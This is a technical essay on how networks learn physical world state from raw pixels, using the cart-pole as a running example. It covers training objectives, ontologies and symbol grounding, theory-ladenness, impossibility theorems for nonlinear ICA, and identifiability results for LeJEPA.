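# Learning the state of the world from raw sensor data, and explaining what was learned in human terms

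## From sensor readings to human descriptions: the problem and its terms

A machine that learns from raw sensor data starts with unlabeled numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera frame. Through training, it can still develop internal variables that track the state of its surroundings, including where things are and how fast they move. Researchers study this as unsupervised and self-supervised learning. Others, in philosophy, knowledge representation and neural network interpretability, study how such variables relate to the words and categories people use. A network may track a falling object very well even if none of its variables corresponds to "object", "height" or "falling", and then people cannot tell from the variables what it has learned correctly.

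The gap between sensor readings and human descriptions has long been called the signal-to-symbol barrier. Achille and Soatto argue in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) that a network can in principle cross this barrier with finite data, but that an outside observer, who can only keep testing the network, cannot in general establish in finite time that it has done so.

### The cart-pole

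A standard test problem from control engineering shows the difficulty at small scale. A cart runs along a straight track and carries a pole on a hinge. A controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright, and a camera films the scene.

The *world state*, written s, consists of the facts that, together with the actions taken, fix what happens next. For the cart-pole these are the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocities of both. (Simulations often use five numbers instead of four, with the angle as a cosine and a sine, so that nothing jumps when the pole completes a turn.) An *observation*, x, is what the sensors deliver at one moment, in this case a single frame. The two are linked by

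x = g(s),

where g covers everything that lies between the state and the pixels, including the lens, the lighting and the colour of the cart. The learner has x but neither s nor g.

Two features of g cause difficulty. First, it is nonlinear. When the cart slides a centimetre to the right, some pixels brighten and others darken, but none changes in proportion to the distance. Second, it loses information. A pole leaning ten degrees produces the same frame whether it is toppling or swinging back up. Velocity has to be estimated from several frames, and the differences between frames can be tiny. If the pole is twenty pixels long in the image and turns at 50 degrees per second, and the camera takes 50 frames per second, the tip moves about a third of a pixel between frames.

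Position, angle and velocity are all *latent variables* for the learner: quantities it never receives directly but which help to explain or predict what it does receive. The part of a network that turns observations into numbers of its own is the *encoder*, h, and those numbers are the *representation*, z. Since one frame is not enough, the encoder usually takes in a history of frames and actions:

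z<sub>t</sub> = h(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>; a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>).

A *world model* adds a learned rule f that predicts how the representation changes under an action, ẑ<sub>t+1</sub> = f(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a *rollout*, in which errors accumulate. Evans, Bošnjak, Buesing and colleagues (2022), in *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)*, give the example of a model that gets 99% of single steps right. Its chance of getting all t steps right is 0.99<sup>t</sup>, which falls to 37% by step 100.

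Researchers use "world model" in different senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, apply the term to a network's readable internal representation of the present state, and leave the effects of actions out of their definition. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, requires a world model to represent change over time, which excludes a summary of a still image. Under the broader usage, one researcher may report "finding a world model" in a network that another would describe as having only an encoder.

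Representations are also much larger than the states they stand for. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports cart-pole experiments in which one network uses 192 numbers and another 1,536 to represent a system whose state takes five. To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the network, take frames for which they know the pole's true angle, and fit a small model, called a *probe*, that predicts the angle from z. The probe has to be small because a large one could compute the angle from any representation that preserved the information, so researchers would learn little about the network from its success.

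### Three ways to train without labels

The oldest of the three main objectives is reconstruction. The encoder compresses a frame into z, a second network called a decoder rebuilds the frame from z, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt frame. In world models such as DreamerV3, which learns control tasks from pixels, the decoder also works on predicted representations, so the system learns to draw frames it has not yet received. Anything visible in a frame must be encoded in z to be rebuilt correctly. But the error weights all pixels equally, regardless of their importance. In a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a pole two pixels wide and twenty long covers about 1% of the image, so a network can lose the pole and still reconstruct nearly everything. Kim judges reconstruction helpful where a task needs geometry, but a liability where it uses limited capacity on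 details irrelevant to action.

In masked training, the second objective, the trainer cuts an image or video clip into patches, removes many of them, and has the network fill in the gaps from what remains. If the missing patches contain the top half of the pole, the network can restore them by continuing the line of the bottom half. If the same patches are missing from several frames in a row, the network can't copy them from a neighbouring frame and needs to have learned some regularity in how poles move. VideoMAE trains a network on video this way. Its targets are still pixels, so a pixel of wood grain on the track counts as much as a pixel of the pole.

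The third objective drops the pixels. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns by predicting the representation of one observation from the representation of a related one, as *DSReg* (2026) defines it; the target may be a later frame or a hidden part of the same one. For a world model the quantity to minimise is, on average over the data,

‖ f(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − z<sub>t+1</sub> ‖² + λΩ.

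The first term is the prediction error, and the network produces both the prediction and its target. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every frame therefore makes perfect predictions but learns nothing. This is called collapse, and the term Ω, with weight λ, is there to prevent it. In LeJEPA, the variant that Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyse in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Ω pushes the representations of the whole dataset towards a round Gaussian cloud, which a constant output cannot form. The argument for JEPAs is that predicting every pixel wastes capacity, but without pixel prediction, no term in the loss compares z with the image. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes the general point that accurate prediction does not imply recovery of the underlying state. For example, if a heavy cart carries a light pole, the cart's motion hardly depends on the pole,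 so a representation of the cart alone would still predict its own future almost perfectly.

None of these objectives refers to angles or carts, and even a complete representation need not contain each physical quantity as a separate number. For example, if the pole has angle θ and angular velocity ω, training might produce z₁ = θ + ω and z₂ = θ − ω, in suitable units. Both quantities can be recovered, since θ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and ω = (z₁ − z₂)/2, so predictions from z₁ and z₂ can be as good as predictions from θ and ω. But a person who sees only z₁ = 0.4 cannot tell whether the pole is leaning or moving. A linear probe can undo this mixture, but it would fail if the mixture were strongly nonlinear, even if all the information were still there.

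### Ontologies

People describe the same scene with *concepts*, units of description that they can apply and reason with, such as "cart", "upright" and "falling". An *ontology* makes a set of concepts explicit. Everyday examples are the column headings of a spreadsheet and the subject headings of a library. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, describes an ontology as a set of classes, attributes and relationships for modeling a domain, along with constraints on their consistent use. He applies the word to anything from a plain glossary to a theory in formal logic. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, uses it more strictly, for a logical theory that accounts for the intended meaning of a vocabulary. He distinguishes this theory from the *conceptualization* behind it, the way of dividing up the world that an Italian and an English version of the ontology could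 share.

A toy ontology for the cart-pole needs five lines:

1. Cart, Pole and Track are classes, and nothing belongs to two of them.
2. Every Pole stands on exactly one Cart, and every Cart runs on exactly one Track.
3. A Cart has a position and a velocity; a Pole has an angle θ from the vertical (between −180° and 180°) and an angular velocity ω.
4. A Pole is Upright if and only if θ lies between −12° and 12°.
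5. A Pole is Falling if and only if it is not Upright and θ × ω > 0.

The product in the last line is positive when the pole leans and turns the same way, that is, when it is moving further from the vertical. All five lines hold whatever the pole happens to be doing. "The pole leans at 20 degrees" is a fact about one moment, and Guarino would put it in a knowledge base alongside the ontology. The 12 degrees are a convention: nothing in the equations of motion changes there, and another person might draw the line at five. (Whether sensor data themselves come free of such choices is a separate dispute.)

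Guarino treats the meaning of a relation such as "above" as a function that picks out, for every possible arrangement of blocks on a table, the pairs of blocks for which the relation holds. In the same way, "falling" is a function c from world states to true or false. Translating a network's representation into the ontology means finding a function t such that t(z<sub>t</sub>) = c(s<sub>t</sub>) in every state. Such a function exists exactly when no falling pole has the same representation as a pole that is not falling. An encoder that takes in one frame at a time fails this test for "falling", which depends on the sign of ω, but can pass it for "upright", which depends only on the angle. Even when t exists, it may be too complicated to find or to trust.

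Gruber points out that a program can commit to an ontology without storing its knowledge in the ontology's terms, as long as its statements are consistent with the definitions. The network can therefore keep its 192 numbers. But consistency is a weak requirement, because a program that prints "upright" at every moment, even while the pole lies on its side, never contradicts any of the five lines.

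### Symbol grounding

The five lines have no connection to the camera. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, named this difficulty and gave its best-known illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any word means. Someone who already speaks another language might succeed, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, because they can draw on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, and he holds that a program which only manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position.

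His remedy starts with sensor data and builds names on top of it. *Iconic representations* are analogue copies of the sensor input, good enough to judge whether two horses look alike. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything a learner might confuse with them. A name attached to a detector for such features is *grounded*, meaning tied to the sensor data in which it holds true, and names built from grounded names are grounded too. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra the first time they see one. "Falling" could likewise be grounded through "leaning" and "turning away from the vertical".

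Harnad proposed using neural networks to find the invariant features. The network would receive sensory images paired with feedback that names them. Systems that learn without labels have no such feedback. They first learn features that are useful for prediction, and the names have to come from somewhere else. Even when names are supplied, their meaning can remain ambiguous. Achille and Soatto observe that a finite set of pictures labelled "kitchen" fits "indoors", "furniture" and "white stuff" equally well, unless the pictures vary in all the ways that kitchens do.

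How much grounding an explanation needs is debatable. Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning is intrinsic to the system, but granted in a footnote that a machine that only has to be useful might not need intrinsic meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate his question for networks that compute over vectors. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" in the literature and treat referential grounding as central, meaning the link between an internal state and the thing it stands for. They argue that adding images to a language model's training is neither necessary nor sufficient for that link. On this view, a camera alone does not give a network's states a reference. An engineer who reads "falling" on a screen supplies the meaning herself, so she may not need the system to have intrinsic meaning. She does need the word to appear when, and only when, the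 pole falls, which is already hard to achieve.

### What an explanation has to achieve

Evans and colleagues compare two ways to explain what a system has learned in human terms. *Post-hoc interpretation* takes a trained network and tries to make sense of its inner state, for instance with probes. The alternative is to constrain the design in advance so that whatever the system learns is readable; their own system produces explicit logical rules. Three demands apply to both approaches, and a system can meet one while failing another.

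The representation has to be accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give this an exact form for worlds without randomness. They call a world model *faithful* if, once it has taken in enough frames, two conditions hold:

- Predicting and encoding agree: f(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) = z<sub>t+1</sub>, so that a step inside the model lands where the encoder would land after the same step in the world.
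- Whenever two moments have the same representation, they have the same world state.

A collapsed encoder satisfies the first condition but fails the second. A model with a perfect encoder and a poor rule f satisfies the second but fails the first, and a probe applied to encoded frames would not detect that failure. Their cart-pole measurements show that good control does not guarantee faithfulness either.

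The explanation must also be understandable, but understandability has no comparable definition. Li and colleagues require a simple mapping from the world to the model's picture of it. Where the world is too complicated for mathematics, they rely on what a person can reasonably understand, a standard they concede is vague. Making an explanation easier to understand can also make it less accurate. "Push left when the pole leans left" is a rule anyone can follow, but it ignores velocity, so it gives the wrong push when the pole is already swinging back fast.

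Finally, the explanation has to be true of what the system does. Suppose a probe reads the pole's angle correctly from z, and a display reports that the controller is pushing left because the pole leans left. The stated reason may be false even if the angle is right. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of a representation contains a model of the world but the later layers of the network use only the other part. Experimenters can test whether the network uses a part by changing it and watching the output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote favourable text when the neuron was fixed at one value and unfavourable text when it was fixed at another, so the neuron did influence the output. It did not determine the output completely, since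 sentiment alone does not settle the next character. For the cart-pole, the matching experiment would alter the part of z that the probe reads as angle and check whether the push changes.

A system built to be readable can meet this last demand more easily, because it runs the same rules that a person reads. This advantage is limited to the rules, however. In the design of Evans and colleagues, a neural network still turns pixels into the symbols the rules use, so a rule about falling poles explains the system's behaviour only if the network produces the symbol for "falling" when a pole falls.

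## How much theory is already in the data and the learner

People build the camera, point it at the cart, decide which recordings to keep and write the training program. These choices can influence what structure a network finds, even when the data has no labels for carts and poles. Philosophers call an observation or a model *theory-laden* when prior assumptions about what exists and what matters have shaped it.

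### Where assumptions enter

Suppose a robot learns from a camera fixed above its workbench, with the cart-pole in view. The choice and placement of the sensor already limit what the network can learn. From the side, a swinging pole sweeps across many pixels. From the end of the track, a pole leaning ten degrees looks about 1.5% shorter than an upright one, and a lean towards the camera looks almost the same as a lean away from it. Andrews (2024) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no measurement can record everything, so whoever designs an instrument commits to recording some things and leaving out others.

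Sampling in time matters too. If a wheel with five identical spokes turns ten times a second and the camera takes 50 frames a second, the wheel advances by exactly one spoke between frames and appears to stand still. The choice of which recordings to keep also shapes the data. An engineer who keeps only the runs in which the pole stayed up will have almost no frames of a falling pole to train on. Boge and de Regt's *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* describes an extreme case. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider can produce about a petabyte of data per second. Trigger systems discard the events that physicists expect to be uninteresting, which leaves some hundreds of megabytes per second that physicists call the "raw data".

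The architecture also adds assumptions. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so its designer assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This works well for the cart, which looks much the same at both ends of the track, but less well for images taken with a wide-angle lens, where a straight pole looks curved near the edge.

The training objective determines which details are worth encoding. If a television is playing behind the cart, a network trained by reconstruction has to encode the programme, whereas a JEPA can leave it out. An engineer who chooses between these objectives is therefore also deciding whether the television is part of the world state.

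Finally, many label-free methods train the network to give similar representations to pairs of images that the designer has chosen to treat as the same. Often the pair is a frame and a cropped, recoloured or mirrored copy of it. Mirroring does no harm if the aim is to tell cats from dogs, but it turns a pole leaning left into a pole leaning right. A network that represents both in the same way has lost the direction of the lean, which determines which way to push.

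### The dispute over theory-free learning

The philosophical dispute over how much theory is already in observation is older than machine learning. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believed that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler, who believed that the earth turns, sees the horizon roll away from a fixed sun. Thomas Kuhn argued similarly in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that Aristotle's followers saw a stone on a chain falling with difficulty, whereas Galileo saw a pendulum.

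Both were writing about trained human observers. Hanson granted that the same light reaches both astronomers' eyes, and a camera on the hill would have recorded the same pixels whatever its owner believed. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to sensors, and anyone who holds that machine learning is theory-laden has to explain how theory enters the data or the learner.

Andrews gives such an explanation in criticising the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise the influence of theory, which many people now expect machine learning to achieve. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any domain knowledge or prior conception of the thing under study. On this view, the design of instruments depends on theory, and numbers become evidence only when someone interprets them. Andrews also draws on the philosopher John Norton, who holds that no rule for generalising from data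 is valid in every domain, and that successful inferences depend on facts about their subject. The "no free lunch" theorems similarly show that no learning rule does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, though Andrews concedes that they hold only in a very artificial setting.

A case from cell biology is closer to the problem of naming what a network has learned. Researchers measure gene activity in single cells, which can give hundreds of thousands of numbers per cell. They use unsupervised methods to compress these measurements into a flat map, then interpret the clusters as kinds of cells. Andrews reports that Chari and Pachter (2021) fitted such data to arbitrary shapes, including a flower and an elephant, and that these shapes preserved distances and neighbourhoods at least as well as the standard maps did. A biologist who sees cell types in such a map may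 therefore be reading her own expectations into it.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reject what they call the "blanket view" that scientific work always requires theory. Their account is *phenomenological* because it likens machine-learning models to the phenomenological models of physics, in which scientists fit a curve to measurements to make predictions, without proposing a mechanism. They contrast these models with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people and links the groups by differential equations. Writing those equations requires some knowledge of infection and immunity. But an engineer who has trained a convolutional network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans of a similar format without knowing anything about knees.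 They call a step in model building *theory-indifferent* if the builder can carry it out without reference to the theory of the domain.

They accept that theory still influences the model. The people who assembled the scans used medical knowledge, and the trained network inherits some of it. This is *theory-infection*: domain theory enters a component of the model but plays no part in building it. They also accept that scientists need theory to use a finished model, and that the builders of some models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, put a great deal of theory into the design. They claim only that builders can get accurate models without using domain theory.

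Both sides agree about AlphaFold, so it cannot settle the dispute. Andrews has to show that success requires domain theory, but the case studies show only that theory helped greatly in one field and that its absence did damage in another. Termine and colleagues have to defend their account of where model building begins. They treat collecting and curating data as an earlier job, usually done by other people, and this definition places much of the theory outside model building.

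They also need to show indifference for the right kind of success. Termine and colleagues measure success by predictive accuracy on new data with the same distribution as the training data. A robot's network could score well and still leave out a light pole on a heavy cart. Their knee network was also trained on labels from a doctor who marked which knees were arthritic. Without labels, something else has to determine which features count.

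There is some evidence that networks can learn physical quantities nobody gave them. Boge and de Regt describe an experiment by Iten and colleagues (2020) in which a network learned to predict the positions of the sun and planets as seen from the earth. In its narrowest layer, Iten and colleagues found angles that describe the orbits as seen from the sun, although nobody had supplied the sun-centred view. But the designers had supplied clean positions instead of photographs of the night sky, and had included a layer with only a few units, which forced the network to form a compact description. Neither choice gave the network information about what orbits what, though the narrow layer in particular must have contributed a lot to the result.

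### Two impossibility results

Mathematicians have shown that the data cannot be enough to solve one precise version of the problem. Suppose the world state consists of quantities s₁, …, sₙ that are *independent*, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. The observation is again x = g(s), with g unknown but this time invertible. In this task, called nonlinear independent component analysis, the learner has to recover the quantities from x alone, up to their order and a change of scale for each.

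If g is linear, the task has a unique solution as long as no more than one of the quantities follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If g can be any smooth function, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed. (Their journal article of 1999 is the usual reference.) The construction goes back to Georges Darmois in the 1950s. Take a robot with two sensor readings, the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ of two pixels. Keep x₁, and replace x₂ by its rank among all the moments at which the first pixel had the same brightness:

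z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

If the second pixel is brighter than at 30% of those moments, then z₂ = 0.3. Whatever x₁ is, z₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent, and together they determine both original readings. The first pixel therefore passes the independence test as one of the true components of the world, a conclusion that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, call absurd. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that one can transform the readings first and then apply the same construction, so almost any mixture of them could pass as a component.

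The Gaussian case needs less machinery. Let s₁ be the cart's position and s₂ the pole's angle, each measured from its average in units of its standard deviation, and suppose that they are independent and Gaussian. (On a working cart-pole they would not be independent, because the controller moves the cart in response to the pole. Independence is already a piece of theory.) Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

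u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var s₂ − Var s₁) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. So u and v are independent standard Gaussians, just like s₁ and s₂. The joint density shows why:

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change: u² + v² = s₁² + s₂².

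Imagine two engineers who disagree about what the camera is filming. One takes s₁ and s₂ as the basic quantities and explains each frame as g(s₁, s₂). The other prefers u and v, and explains each frame as

g′(u, v) = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2).

When the cart is one unit to the right and the pole leans one unit to the right, the first engineer writes (1, 1) and the second writes (1.41, 0), but they predict the same picture. They also agree on how often each picture should appear, so a billion frames would not favour either of them. Yet moving the cart without changing the pole's angle changes both of the second engineer's numbers, u and v. Under these assumptions, more data will not stop a network from mixing two physical quantities.

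With other distributions, a plain rotation can be detected. If s₁ and s₂ are spread evenly over a square, rotating by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, where an extreme value of u forces v to be close to zero. Linear methods use this kind of dependence to find the right axes. The dependence no longer identifies the axes if g is unrestricted, because one can transform each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and transform the results back into uniform variables. For variables between 0 and 1, these steps turn the pair (0.84, 0.50) into (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24). Over the whole dataset, the new pairs fill the square as evenly as the old ones.

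Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general theorem of this kind. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its numbers. For any two or more independent factors s whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(s) has the same distribution as s, but every component of f(s) depends on every component of s almost everywhere. Observations alone cannot distinguish a world built from s from one built from f(s), so a representation learned only from observations must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires *inductive biases*, or built-in preferences, about both the model and the data. The model's biases lead training to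 select particular solutions, which will be wrong if the data don't fit those biases.

They also tested how well the biases in existing methods worked. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which reconstructs its input from a representation that training pushes towards independent Gaussians. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels. When they used a setting that had scored well on a different dataset by a different measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 54.9% of trials.

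The pictures were small, mostly artificial and in no particular order, so the results are weak evidence about large video models. People also chose the "true" factors. The images in dSprites, one of the datasets, show white figures generated by varying shape, size, orientation and position, and a network scored well by matching that list.

Neither theorem rules out a network learning the world state, because u and v mix the quantities without losing information, like the sum and difference of angle and angular velocity in the earlier example. Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly note that a variational autoencoder can find the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie, but that the individual coordinates have no guaranteed meaning. The data don't determine which directions correspond to "position" and "angle". This ambiguity therefore affects explanation in human terms more than it affects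 control. Darmois's construction also treats the observations as independent samples, like a shuffled pile of photographs. Several later theorems recover the separate quantities by using the order of the frames or by restricting g.

### What "minimally theory-laden" can mean

Some assumptions are unavoidable, so it matters which ones a system uses. The assumption that the state changes little from one frame to the next holds for carts, clouds and traffic, but the assumption that a rigid pole turns on a hinge under gravity holds for very few scenes. Theory-indifference is most convincing as a claim that a system's assumptions apply widely. The network for brain scans can also be used for knee scans because the assumptions in its architecture are about images, not organs.

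General assumptions can be insufficient or false for a particular task. Boge and de Regt think that unsupervised searches for new phenomena in particle physics are unlikely to work robustly without considerable help from theory. The assumption that mirror images show the same scene can be applied to any camera's images, but it would ruin the cart-pole controller, which must tell left from right.

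A system can reasonably be called minimally theory-laden if its assumptions are few, apply across many domains, and are stated openly enough to be checked against the case at hand. The last condition is the easiest to neglect, because many assumptions sit in default settings that nobody thinks of as theory. For example, the code that loads the images may mirror frames by default, which treats a pole leaning left as the same as one leaning right. If the engineer has written this assumption down, she can find the mistake by looking at two pictures of the pole. Otherwise, she may spend a long time looking for the fault in the network.

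## Theorems on recovering the world state from observations

Shuffled frames do not determine which directions in a representation are position and angle. Keeping the frames in their original order adds information, because a learner can compare each frame with the next. Whether this information is enough is a question of *identifiability*. A training problem identifies the latent variables if every solution recovers them up to a stated ambiguity. In May 2026 Klindt and colleagues proved the first identifiability result for a JEPA, and other groups have since extended it.

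### Grades of identifiability

As before, s is the world state and z is the representation. The weakest useful guarantee is that z = φ(s) for some smooth, invertible map φ. z then keeps all the information about the state, so a controller can work from it. But a person who wants the pole's angle has to learn the inverse of φ from frames with known angles, and she may need a great many such frames because φ can bend the state space in any smooth way.

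A linear guarantee is far more useful. It has the form z = As, where A is an invertible matrix, so each number in z is a weighted sum of the true quantities. If the state has four quantities, four labelled frames are enough to work out A, as long as the labels are exact and the four states are linearly independent. A linear probe can then recover every quantity exactly. In some theorems A is an orthogonal matrix, written Q, which only rotates or reflects the state space. This preserves distances, so any two states are as far apart in z as they are in the world.

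The best guarantee is recovery up to order and sign, where each number in z is one physical quantity or its negative. Someone can then find the angle by tilting the pole in front of the camera and watching which number changes and in which direction. Some theorems guarantee recovery of each quantity separately but on an unknown scale, like an unmarked thermometer that shows which of two days was hotter but not by how much.

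### The LeJEPA theorem

Klindt and colleagues consider pairs of observations, such as two frames of a video taken a moment apart. Let s be the state at the first frame and s′ the state at the second. They make three assumptions about the world:

1. The quantities in s are independent of each other, and the next value of each depends only on its own current value.
2. The process is stationary, so s and s′ have the same distribution.
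3. Noise is additive: s<sub>i</sub>′ = m<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>) + η<sub>i</sub>, where m<sub>i</sub> is some function and the noise η<sub>i</sub> does not depend on s<sub>i</sub>.

The cart-pole violates the first assumption because the pole's next angle depends on its angular velocity as well as its current angle. A room with a flickering lamp and a swaying curtain would come closer to satisfying it.

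For the main theorem they also assume that each quantity is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that it drifts back towards its mean:

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive views. If ρ = 0.9, a quantity now at 1 will next be at 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

The learner never observes any of this. LeJEPA minimises the average of ‖z′ − z‖², the squared distance between the representations of the two frames, while keeping the representations of the whole dataset in a round Gaussian cloud. The theorem assumes the Gaussian condition holds exactly. It also omits the predictor f, because LeJEPA pulls successive representations together directly.

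Every coordinate of z has variance 1, so the average squared change in one coordinate between successive views is 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between its values in the two views. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the correlation. The proof depends on how much correlation a nonlinear coordinate can have.

Take a coordinate that depends on a single true quantity s. One can write it as a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials:

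s, (s² − 1)/√2, (s³ − 3s)/√6, …

These parts are uncorrelated with each other. The linear part has correlation ρ between views. For the quadratic part, the covariance of s² and s′² is 2ρ² and the variance of s² is 2, so the correlation is ρ². In general, the part of degree k has correlation ρ<sup>k</sup>. If w<sub>k</sub> is the share of the coordinate's variance in the part of degree k, the total correlation is

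w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that is half linear and half quadratic reaches 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Its contribution to the loss is 0.29, compared with 0.20 for a purely linear one. The same argument works for coordinates that depend on several quantities, so at the minimum every coordinate is linear. Since the coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the matrix that links them to the state is orthogonal:

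z = Qs.

Klindt and colleagues write this as h(z) = Qz, where z is the true state and h is the entire mapping from state to representation. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard facts about Hermite polynomials.

The Gaussian condition would not be enough without the order of the frames. One test case rotates each point of a two-dimensional state around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. Each ring of the Gaussian cloud rotates onto itself, so the cloud looks the same afterwards, even though straight lines through the origin have become spirals. Successive frames reveal the distortion because neighbouring states at slightly different distances from the origin rotate by different angles, which tends to move them apart and raises the loss.

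Real training stops short of the minimum, so the theorem comes with an error bound. Each unit of variance in a nonlinear part costs at least 2ρ − 2ρ² = 2ρ(1 − ρ) in the loss. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the nonlinear variance is therefore at most D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). If ε is the error in the covariance of z, the average squared distance between z and the nearest rotation of s is at most

D + (ε + D)².

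With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.01, D is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.054. With ρ = 0.99 and the same errors, D is 0.45 and the bound rises to 0.67. When frames are very close together, even a badly distorted coordinate barely changes between them, so distortion adds little to the loss.

### Why the latents have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for LeJEPA, that among all worlds meeting the three assumptions, only those with Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. In linear independent component analysis, by contrast, Gaussian quantities are the ones that no method can separate.

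The argument concerns the function φ of a quantity s that changes most slowly over time, since this is the function that training finds. If p is the probability density of s, then φ satisfies

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

for some positive number λ. For linear recovery φ has to be a straight line, φ = as + b. Then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = a, and the equation becomes (log p)′ = −λ(s + b/a). The slope of log p is itself a straight line, so log p is a downward parabola, and p is Gaussian.

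For other distributions, the slowest function still always rises or always falls, so it preserves the order of values, but it is curved. Suppose a cart is equally likely to be anywhere on a track from 0 to 1, and training only requires coordinates to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The slowest function is then proportional to cos(πs), where s is the cart's position. Moving from 0.45 to 0.55 changes its value about six times as much as moving from 0 to 0.1. Someone who reads changes in this value as distances will underestimate movements near the ends of the track.

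The converse also assumes that each latent lies on a number line. The angle of a pole that can turn all the way round lies on a circle, where 359 degrees is next to 1 degree. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* that linear recovery is also possible for some latents of this kind, such as directions spread evenly over a sphere and pairs of joint angles spread evenly over a torus. Training must then push the representation towards an even spread over the same shape instead of a Gaussian distribution.

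They tested this on images of a two-jointed arm and measured recovery by R², the share of the variance in the true values that a linear readout accounts for. The matching target gave R² = 0.996 in five runs out of ten, while the other five got stuck and averaged 0.60. A Gaussian target gave 0.49. Part of this gap arose because the Gaussian representation had only two numbers while the score covered four (the cosine and sine of each angle), so it could not have scored much above 0.5. In a fairer test with a pair of 64-dimensional spheres, the matching target scored 0.97 and a Gaussian target with enough dimensions scored 0.79. The right target still helped considerably, but the engineer has to know the shape of the state space before training.

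### Tests on pixels and photographs

On artificial data that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latents with R² above 0.999. With 4,096 latents, R² fell to 0.66 until they enlarged the training batches from 256 examples to 1,024. The encoder in these runs had an architecture designed to undo the artificial g, so the results show that training can find the solution at this scale, but not that an ordinary network would. An ordinary network reached an R² of 0.99 with eight latents.

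A harder test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, rendered at 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers first drew the joint angles from a Gaussian and moved them by the random drift that the theorem assumes. A linear readout reached R² = 0.95 at best. Next they took the angles from 10,000 recordings of the arm under a trained controller. From consecutive frames, the readout recovered the shoulder angle with R² = 0.71 and the wrist angle not at all (R² = −0.03). Frames eight steps apart gave the best overall result, with R² = 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. This fits the error bound, since the angles in consecutive frames had correlations of about 0.999.

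The recordings violated several assumptions at once: the wrist spent much of its time near two positions, the shoulder sometimes turned more than half a circle, and the joints changed at different rates. One therefore can't attribute the drop to non-Gaussian angles alone. Klindt and colleagues still conclude that random exploration makes better training data than the movements of a controller pursuing a goal. This is inconvenient for robotics, where people often have recordings of competent behaviour instead.

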